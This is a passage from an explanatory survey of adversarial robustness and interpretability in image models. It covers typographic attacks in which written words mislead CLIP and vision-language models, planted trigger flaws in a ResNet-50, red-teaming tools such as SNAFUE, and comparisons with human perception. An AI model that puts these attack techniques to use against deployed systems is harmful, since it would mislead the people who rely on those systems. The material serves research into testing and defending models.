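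Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, described units with logical combinations of concepts. They studied 512 units in a network that recognises scenes. For each unit, they marked the half a per cent of places in a set of photographs where it was most active. They then searched for a combination of labelled concepts that covered the same places, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", and scored the fit as

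fit = area where the unit is active and the description holds ÷ area where at least one of these is true

With up to ten concepts per description, the average fit was 0.099. At that fit, two areas of the same size share only about 18 per cent of their area, so the descriptions are rough.

Mu and Andreas used descriptions of individual units to correctly predict some changes that would fool image classifiers. A unit for water that isn't blue contributed strongly to the label "swimming hole", so making the water blue should weaken that label. When they did this, the label changed to "grotto" in several networks. Another unit contributed to "clean room" but also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the label to "clean room", though not in all the networks. Mu and Andreas suggest that the first failure comes from biases in the training photographs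 and that the igloo failure is specific to one network.

Mu and Andreas also used a unit's description to predict a mistake by a model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another. The unit responded to the word "nobody" and contributed to the output "contradiction". The model correctly classified "The ladies are cooking" as following from a sentence about three women preparing a meal. When they changed it to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", which neither follows from the first sentence nor contradicts it, the model's output was "contradiction". This isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense, because the edit changed the correct answer.

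How well a description fits a unit does not reliably predict errors unless one also considers which concept it describes. In the scene network, the better a unit's description fit, the more accurate the network tended to be on pictures that activated that unit, with a correlation of 0.31. In the sentence model the correlation was −0.60, because easily described units were often crude shortcuts like the one for "nobody".

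### Written labels

The best-known prediction concerns CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found that many of CLIP's units respond both to a thing and to writing associated with it. One unit, for example, responds to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs. Writing dollar signs over a photograph of a dog should therefore push CLIP's label towards "piggy bank", and the researchers found this effect when they tested it.

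*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* measured how often this works by printing a word eight times across each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counting how often the model ranked the intended label first. The table shows four of the results.

| Text added | Intended label | How the researchers found the text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | Inspecting units | 95.4% |
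| "shark" | Great white shark | Trying class names | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | Inspecting units | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | Inspecting units | 36.4% |

Once the researchers knew that CLIP reads text, they could find attacks without looking at its units. They searched the short ImageNet class names and found that "pizza", "rifle" and "iPod", among others, also worked. Inspecting units still helped them find less obvious text, such as "meow", which is not a class name.

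The more important forecast was that written words in general would mislead this kind of model. According to the paper's credits, Alec Radford proposed the attacks after the team discovered that CLIP was using text to classify pictures. In this case, understanding how the model worked led the team to a kind of failure they had not yet seen.

However, a catalogue of units is incomplete. *Multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's article announcing the work, reports that CLIP can often identify photographs of San Francisco, but that the researchers never found a San Francisco unit. They suspect that the information is spread across many units. Forecasts based on single units would miss failures that depend on concepts stored this way.

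### Do newer models still fall for written labels?

Many image models can be fooled by a written word placed next to an object, although the best ones tested now resist simple labels. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,162 photographs of everyday objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. Models had to choose between the object and the word, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. Across 99 models similar to CLIP, accuracy on these photographs was on average 26 percentage points lower than on the same photographs with the words covered. One of OpenAI's CLIP models fell from 99.2 to 33.9 per cent, which means it usually chose the word.

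Models that can discuss a picture varied widely in how much their scores fell. GPT-4o fell only from 99.5 to 96.8 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 99.3 to 91.1 per cent. LLaVA, an open model, processes pictures with the CLIP model that did so badly. Its 7-billion-parameter version fell from 97.5 to 58.4 per cent, and its 34-billion-parameter version from 99.0 to 84.9 per cent. A larger language model can apparently make up for some of CLIP's weakness.

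Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, tested four models on the same photographs and on a harder set, for which a vision-language model wrote the misleading text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Handwritten notes | Text composed by a model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1 | 54.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 92.9 | 11.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.7 | 17.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.7 | 4.5 |

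Some of the errors in the last column may be ordinary mistakes. Lu and colleagues don't report each model's accuracy on that set without the misleading text, so we can't tell how many. On a mixed sample of 600 pictures, two of the models had an average accuracy of 88.9 per cent without misleading text and 57.1 per cent with it, so the text probably caused most of the errors.

None of these results covers the strongest models of late 2026, but *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each test picture had two texts in the same place, one drawn in sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. People read the shaded text correctly in 96.3 per cent of pictures, but none of the six models did so in more than 1 per cent. When the researchers shrank the pictures until the outlines disappeared, the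 models read the shaded text almost perfectly. Newer models evidently still read differently from people, but they were only copying out words, so the test doesn't show whether a false label would make them misidentify an object. Researchers also continue to study the attack outside the laboratory, for example with printed stickers that mislead household robots (*Not What You Asked For*, 2026).

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the meaning of the text causes the failure. Blurring the text, rotating it or changing its font raised average accuracy on the mixed sample from 57.1 to 64.6 per cent. Deleting the text, or replacing it with nonsense or a neutral word, raised accuracy to 86.6 per cent, close to the figure for clean pictures. In a further experiment, replacement text had little effect when it was irrelevant to the question. We can therefore predict that a written word is most likely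 to mislead a model when it looks like a possible answer.

In this case, understanding the model has also helped make it less vulnerable. CLIP's attention heads move information between positions in the picture. A method called Dyslexify finds the heads that transmit information about written words and switches them off without retraining the model. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, this raised accuracy on attacked pictures from 37.2 to 64.8 per cent. The attacks came from existing collections and were not designed to get around the change. The repair is also specific to text, so there is no reason to expect it to help against faint changes to pixels.

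### Working back from an attack

Researchers can also find the attack first and look for the concept afterwards. Ordinary optimised patches often look like meaningless patterns, but Stephen Casper, Max Nadeau and Gabriel Kreiman made patches that are more likely to resemble something people recognise by adjusting the internal values of an image generator. If a patch that looks like a strawberry makes the network output "goose", strawberries in general may fool it.

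That conclusion could be wrong, because even a recognisable patch may work through some hidden pattern in it, as Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. Their method, SNAFUE, makes synthetic patches and then searches a collection of natural images for those that produce the most similar activations in the network. It pastes these into other pictures and keeps the ones that fool the network most effectively. Nobody has optimised the natural images against the network, so a hidden pattern is less likely to explain their success.

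This partly automates finding failures like the baseball. It supports claim (c) only if the concept predicts something new, for example that photographs of other strawberries will fool the network.

### Planted flaws

With an ordinary network, nobody knows how many failures a tool has missed. Casper and colleagues avoided this problem by planting 12 flaws in a ResNet-50 and asking people to find them. They trained the network to give a wrong label whenever a particular trigger appeared.

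| Kind of trigger | Example | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted patch | A strawberry on a picture of a red wolf gives "goose" | 92–98% |
| Style of the whole picture | The texture of elephant skin gives "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Object already in the photograph | A fork gives "cicada" | 31–43% |

They then used nine tools that generate or select images to reveal what triggers a given label. A separate group of 100 people saw the images from each tool, and another group saw the images from all nine. For each flaw, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be correct 12.5 per cent of the time.

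No single tool led people to the right trigger more than half the time on average. Some correct answers must have been lucky guesses. If people who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random, a score of 50 per cent would mean only about 43 per cent of people had recognised it. None of the tools worked for the style triggers. Showing people the images from all nine tools gave the best result, but not by a statistically significant margin.

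The best tools included the recognisable patches and SNAFUE, which both came from work on attacks. Images of what activates the network's internal units helped less than images generated directly for the affected label. This is discouraging for forecasts based on single units, although Casper and colleagues chose the ten most relevant units for each flaw.

In some ways, the test was easier than finding real flaws. The researchers applied the tools to the label they had tampered with, whereas someone checking an unfamiliar network would have to consider all 1,000 labels. Participants also chose from eight options that included the right answer. Casper and colleagues add that planted flaws tend to be unusually strong associations, which may make them easier to find. The sample of 12 flaws was also small, and a different survey might have given different results.

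Casper and colleagues also tested 16 tools that highlight the parts of a picture that influenced the label. These tools had a further advantage because the pictures already contained the trigger, but most still struggled to mark it better than a simple edge detector.

### How many forecasts fail?

Outside the planted-flaw test, most published forecasts are successes the researchers chose to show. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that not every comparison between classes reveals a useful patch, and that some features on the map may have no effect when pasted into a picture. They also tested only one network. Mu and Andreas show correct forecasts without saying how many they tried.

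ImageNet's 1,000 classes form 499,500 pairs. If only one pair in a thousand had a failure like the baseball, there would still be about 500 to choose from. A few striking examples could therefore come from a method that almost always fails. The success rate of two in five doesn't rule this out, because it measures how often the chosen patches worked, not how often a forecast led to a working patch.

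The forecast about written labels is better supported. Westerhoff and colleagues used 206 words and 660 kinds of object, and tested every model on the same photographs instead of choosing the ones that fooled each model. The average loss of 26 points is therefore a fair measure of how well the general forecast holds for models like CLIP.

For other concepts, researchers could pick units or class pairs at random, write down a forecast for each, and test every forecast. Pasting in unrelated objects of the same size would show how much of the effect came from the concept itself.

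### Faint changes and comparisons between models

All the successful forecasts above involve objects, colours or words that people can see. One reason may be how researchers describe units. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) criticises Mu and Andreas's method for covering only the highest activations. A pasted igloo can push a unit into that range, where the unit's description applies. An imperceptible perturbation may instead shift many units slightly, and descriptions of their strongest responses are little help in predicting those shifts. In toy models, researchers have predicted such perturbations from the overlaps between feature directions, which doesn't require naming the features.

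These forecasts also don't usually identify which individual pictures will fail. Across all the patches that Carter and colleagues tested, about two in five photographs changed to the predicted class, but the map didn't show which ones. The network's own scores might, but none of the studies compares them with a forecast from concepts, so it is unknown whether concepts would improve on the scores for a particular picture.

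Predicting which of two models is more vulnerable overall is a different problem. The number of copy-and-paste failures that people find depends partly on how long they look. That number may also have little to do with robust accuracy, because a pasted baseball changes some pixels far more than the usual budget of 4/255 allows. A network could resist every change within that budget and still mistake a whale with a baseball pasted beside it for a shark. Westerhoff and colleagues ranked models by their vulnerability to written labels, but they measured it by attacking the models. To test whether concepts can rank models, researchers would have to inspect several networks and commit to a ranking before anyone measured their robust accuracy.

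## Whether recognisable features are safer or only familiar

CLIP recognises written words, as people do, and a word on a sticky note can change its label for the object beside the note. A feature can therefore be easy for people to recognise and still be useful to an attacker.

### Two properties, four combinations

A feature is familiar if people can recognise or name it. It is safe for a stated perturbation budget if the model still reads it correctly after any input change within that budget. A feature can have either property without the other.

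| | Safe | Not safe |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Overall brightness, read by a linear classifier | "Striped wing", read by an ordinary concept bottleneck model |
| Unfamiliar | The number of bright pixels, as a sign of the digit 8 | The faint patterns in adversarial perturbations |

The linear classifier is the one for Nakkiran's black and white pictures, and the faint patterns are those that networks learned from pictures with wrong labels. "Striped wing" is as familiar as brightness, but attacks on concept bottleneck models can erase such concepts.

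The bright-pixel example comes from Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. In MNIST, the number of pixels above half brightness helps predict whether a digit is an 8. Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.4, a dark pixel at 0.05 can rise only to 0.45 and a bright one at 0.95 can fall only to 0.55. Neither crosses 0.5, so the count hardly changes. People can understand this feature once it is described to them, but they don't recognise an 8 by counting bright pixels.

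Whether a feature is safe to rely on also depends on the model. Nakkiran's overfitted ResNet-18 was vulnerable to adversarial attack even though brightness was the only useful feature in its training images.

### The argument from human robustness

A common argument for expecting familiar features to be safe appears in Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*. It has two premises and a conclusion:

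- People recognise things by interpretable features, such as the strokes of a digit.
- People resist adversarial examples.
- A model that uses the same features will therefore resist them too.

Pan and Zhang themselves qualify the premise about interpretable features, noting that someone may recognise a digit as a 4 at once, without breaking it down into strokes.

The conclusion also depends on what "using the same features" means. Pan and Zhang call a model interpretable by a person, on a given input, if each step the model takes closely matches a step in the person's processing. If the match also holds on attacked pictures, the model is by definition robust wherever the person is, but we can't infer anything about attacked pictures from a match that holds only on ordinary ones.

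Nobody can compare a network with a brain step by step, so Pan and Zhang relied on a user's judgement instead. They trained small networks one layer at a time, showed the user what each unit responded to in sample pictures, froze the units that the user found meaningful, and retrained the rest. The training also rewarded sparse activations and discouraged new units from duplicating approved ones. The table shows accuracy on handwritten digits under projected gradient descent attacks.

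| Network | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 | Budget 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.2% | 26.5% | 3.7% |
| Sparse activations only | 77.7% | 35.5% | 5.1% |
| Units approved by a user | 79.1% | 39.2% | 6.1% |

At a budget of 0.2, sparsity alone accounts for 9 of the 12.7 points gained. The user's choices may not explain the rest, because the sparse network apparently also lacked the penalty on duplicate units and the layer-by-layer training. On coloured digits, the approved units did much better than sparsity alone at a budget of 0.1 (32.1 against 19.0 per cent accuracy), but at 0.2 every network was below 4 per cent. Pan and Zhang also report gains at larger budgets under a different attack, but that attack was far too weak to show robustness. At a budget of 0.3, it left the coloured-digit network with 57.9 per cent accuracy, whereas projected gradient descent left it with 2.2 per cent.

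### How well people resist small changes

If adversarial examples are pictures that a person would still judge correctly, people resist all of them by definition. It is more useful to claim that no change within the perturbation budget alters what people see.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested 38 people. Each picture appeared for about 63 milliseconds before the viewer chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The researchers designed changes to each picture that would fool ten networks at once, some with an added layer that imitates the blur of human peripheral vision. They limited the changes to 32/255, which people could see but which did not normally alter their answer when they had plenty of time.

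In the cat and dog group, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on attacked pictures than on clean ones. The attack might just have made the pictures harder to see, so Elsayed and colleagues also added each perturbation upside down, which kept its size and texture but broke its connection with the picture. Of the 35 people, 22 were less accurate with the real attack than with the upside-down version. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as cat or dog for an aeroplane altered so that the networks would classify it as a dog. They chose the class the attack targeted more often than chance.

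In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit and used smaller changes, from 2/255 to 16/255. In each of three main experiments, nearly 400 people saw two altered versions of the same picture and chose the one that looked more like a given class. In one experiment, participants might choose which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat, after the researchers had altered one towards "cat" and the other towards a different class.

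The attack had a small but reliable effect on people's choices. In the omelette-style experiment, their choices matched the attack on 52 per cent of trials at a budget of 2/255, compared with 85.3 per cent for a network the attack was not designed for. The effect grew with the budget. But when people had to name what was in an altered picture, they made few mistakes even at 16/255. Their perception evidently registers some of the patterns that fool networks, but those patterns rarely determine what people say they see. This also weakens the premise that people rely only on features they can name, since few could have said what made one omelette more cat-like.

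Researchers disagree about how well people can understand what fools a network. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can anticipate a network's labels for many kinds of adversarial image, including some that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this agreement between people and networks to educated guesses, which people could make by using superficial features such as colour to choose from a short list of labels. Agreement fell almost to chance when these factors were controlled.

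People may seem robust partly because researchers can't attack them the way they attack networks. An attacker can compute a network's gradients but not a brain's, so these experiments used perturbations designed for networks. Some ordinary networks would also look robust if tested only with perturbations designed for other networks, since Nakkiran's special perturbations almost never fooled a network other than their target. Elsayed and colleagues leave open whether people with enough time are really more robust, perhaps because of feedback connections in the brain, or are vulnerable to attacks that researchers don't yet know how to make.

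Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, came closer to attacking a brain directly. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, and trained a network to predict the responses. Each day they used this network to design perturbations, showed the monkey the perturbed images and retrained the network on the new recordings. Between the second and sixth days, the effect of their smallest perturbations grew 2.7 times. The sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The sites could be more sensitive than these measurements suggest, because the attacks relied on an imperfect model of them.

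Attacks designed on robust networks also work much better on people than attacks designed on ordinary networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, asked people to sort pictures into nine animal categories after seeing each for 200 milliseconds. With an ℓ2 budget of 30, perturbations from a robust ResNet-50 changed about 90 per cent of people's answers, while those from an ordinary network had almost no effect. When the researchers targeted a particular category, people chose it 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent by chance. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

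That budget is large for a robustness test. Spread evenly over a picture of 150,528 values, it changes each by about 20/255, five times the usual ImageNet budget. Some of the altered pictures may have looked more like the new animal, in which case the viewers weren't making a mistake. The result is good evidence that robust networks and people respond to similar changes, but it doesn't show that people are as fragile as standard networks. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) extends the comparison to human brain scans, mostly using changes too faint to notice, and again reports a match for robust networks but not for standard ones.

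### Sharing a concept without sharing the way of detecting it

Even if people were perfectly robust, a model could share their concepts and still be vulnerable to adversarial attacks. For example, a person and a network might agree about which wings are striped in every ordinary photograph. The person may see a few long dark bands, while the network adds up thousands of slight cues. An attacker can shift those cues together while leaving the bands clearly visible. Training on concept labels rewards the right answer on training pictures but doesn't directly limit how the network reaches it.

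This is the main gap in the argument from human robustness. To close it, a designer would also have to make the model's detector behave like a person's on attacked pictures. Adversarial training does something close to this.

The brain's individual features may not be safe to copy, either. Guo and colleagues identified the kind of picture that each recording site responded to most strongly, then altered pictures it normally responded to weakly. An average ℓ2 change of 4.0 was enough to make a site respond as strongly as it did to its preferred kind. At an ℓ2 change of 10, the average response was 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for preferred pictures. The altered pictures usually didn't look like the site's preferred kind. If people still recognise such pictures correctly, their robustness may come from how the brain combines many responses. A model that copied only the individual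 features would then miss what makes human recognition robust.

### What a model ignores

Adversarial examples contain changes that a model responds to and people ignore. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) studies the opposite case, in which people notice changes that a model ignores. A model metamer is an input that differs from a natural picture or sound but produces nearly the same activations at a chosen stage of the model.

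To make a metamer, the researchers recorded a network's activations for a natural picture, then started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the activations matched. Engstrom and colleagues used much the same procedure to recover pictures. The researchers kept a metamer only if its activations matched the original's far better than those of two random pictures match each other, and if the network gave it the same label as the original. About 20 people per experiment then chose which of 16 categories each metamer belonged to.

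For ordinary networks, people could recognise metamers from the early stages but did little better than chance on those from the last stages. Many of these looked like noise, although the network treated them as, say, a picture of a dog. Adversarial training made the metamers much easier to recognise, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not. People still recognised late-stage metamers from every robust network less well than natural pictures, and choosing from 16 fixed options probably raised the scores.

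If robustness itself made a network's features familiar, more robust networks should have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 vision models, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73, but most of it came from the difference between models with and without adversarial training. Across 25 adversarially trained models, it was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet, an older image classifier. One filtered out fine detail before shrinking its internal maps, and the other began with a stage modelled on the visual cortex. The two were about equally robust, but people recognised the metamers of the network with filtering much more often.

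Robust accuracy covers pictures within a small distance of a natural one, while a metamer can be any distance away. A model can therefore give the right answer for every picture within that distance and still classify a patch of noise far from any natural picture as a dog. A newer method, *MAME*, uses people's responses to guide the search for metamers.

### The selection argument

Researchers usually choose a perturbation budget so that the change is small or, as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues put it, "even imperceptible". This choice may explain some of the alignment between robust networks and people.

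Suppose that people notice a change only if it is larger than some size n, and that researchers set the attack budget to n. Adversarial training then discourages the network from relying on any feature that an attacker can reverse within that budget. Reversing the remaining features takes a change larger than n, which people would notice. The network therefore relies on features that people would notice being reversed, because the definition of the attack ruled out most of the alternatives.

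This argument explains why changes to the surviving features are visible, but not why those features should be meaningful. The bright-pixel count is an unfamiliar feature, yet reversing it also takes a visible change. The premise is also only approximately true, because no single size separates noticeable changes from unnoticeable ones. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey designed to measure this, in which 330 people tried to tell clean pictures from pictures altered by 1/255 to 8/255.

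If the argument is right, alignment should be weaker when the budget has less to do with perception. Experiments with sound provide some evidence for this. Feather and colleagues trained speech recognition networks against changes to either the raw sound wave or a cochleagram, a representation modelled on the inner ear. Both kinds of training made the networks robust, but people recognised the metamers more easily when training had used the cochleagram, in both network designs tested. The budget closer to human hearing therefore produced more human-like networks. This isn't a clean test, because the two kinds of training may also have differed in strength.

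The size of the budget matters too. Gaziv and colleagues compared networks trained with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. Among perturbations of the same size, those designed on the network trained at 3 changed people's answers most. Srinivas and colleagues had also found that alignment peaked at moderate robustness, using a measure that didn't involve people.

A budget could also cover changes that people notice easily. Suppose an attacker can recolour a picture in any way but can't alter its shapes. A network trained against this attack would have to ignore colour, although people use colour to tell lemons from limes. In malware detection, an attacker might be allowed any change that leaves the program working. Robust training should then favour features the program needs to run, which a programmer might not recognise. The selection argument predicts weaker alignment with human perception in both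 cases, but these are thought experiments.

Selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Feather and colleagues showed each network's metamers to other networks, which generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from an ordinary ResNet-50 but did better with those from adversarially trained versions. Adversarial training therefore seems to remove quirks of individual networks, which would make the remaining features more familiar to both people and other networks. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that people and networks align because both are sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. To separate this explanation from selection, researchers could train networks with perturbation budgets that are equally demanding but less matched to human perception. If people and networks still aligned, shared patterns in natural images would be the better explanation.

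### When keeping the same answer is a mistake

A perturbation budget can also be large enough to let an attacker change what a picture shows. A network that keeps its answer after such a change is stable but wrong. Tramèr and colleagues call these inputs invariance adversarial examples because the network's answer stays the same when it should change.

The researchers made the altered images from handwritten digits. For each digit, a program searched the training set for the nearest digit of a different class, after trying small rotations and shifts, and moved the original as far towards it as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and normal digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70 per cent of the people agreed on a new label. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, 37 per cent of the automated examples and 88 per cent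 of the handmade ones succeeded.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network that was mathematically proven to keep the correct original label for at least 87 per cent of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automated examples, it gave the original label 96 per cent of the time, but its labels matched people's only 63 per cent of the time. On the handmade examples, they matched 12 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even when the changes had turned the image into a different digit and made that label wrong.

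An undefended network agreed with people on 51 per cent of the digits they had relabelled after alterations with a budget of 0.4, compared with 16 per cent for a network adversarially trained at 0.3. Agreement fell as the researchers increased the training budget. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training attacks helped, but at large budgets these networks still did worse than the undefended one.

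A better measure of distance would help, but a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. If a measure always placed pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes, anyone with one labelled example per class could classify a new picture perfectly by finding the nearest example. Simple norms fall far short. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' illustrations, an ℓ2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible.

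A budget of 0.4 is 102/255, far above what researchers use for photographs. But Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found a related problem at the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Three team members and GPT-4 tried to label each of the 2,629 attacked test pictures that the team's best model got wrong. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 pictures no longer fitted their labels.

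If people could correctly label every attacked picture that the model got right, they would average about 90 per cent accuracy on the whole attacked test set. That figure comes from only three people, all involved in the research, and from attacks aimed at the model, so attacks aimed at people might lower it. Still, 100 per cent robust accuracy on this benchmark would probably mean ignoring some changes that people notice. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.7 to 79.5 per cent.

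Some pictures may have no single correct label to preserve. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes digits generated near the boundaries between a network's classes to study how people's answers vary. After excluding unreliable participants, the researchers had answers from 246 people for 19,943 of these images. A robustness test that accepts only the original label can penalise a model for agreeing with people. In 39 per cent of Bartoldson and colleagues' invalid pictures, most human raters chose the same "wrong" class as the model.
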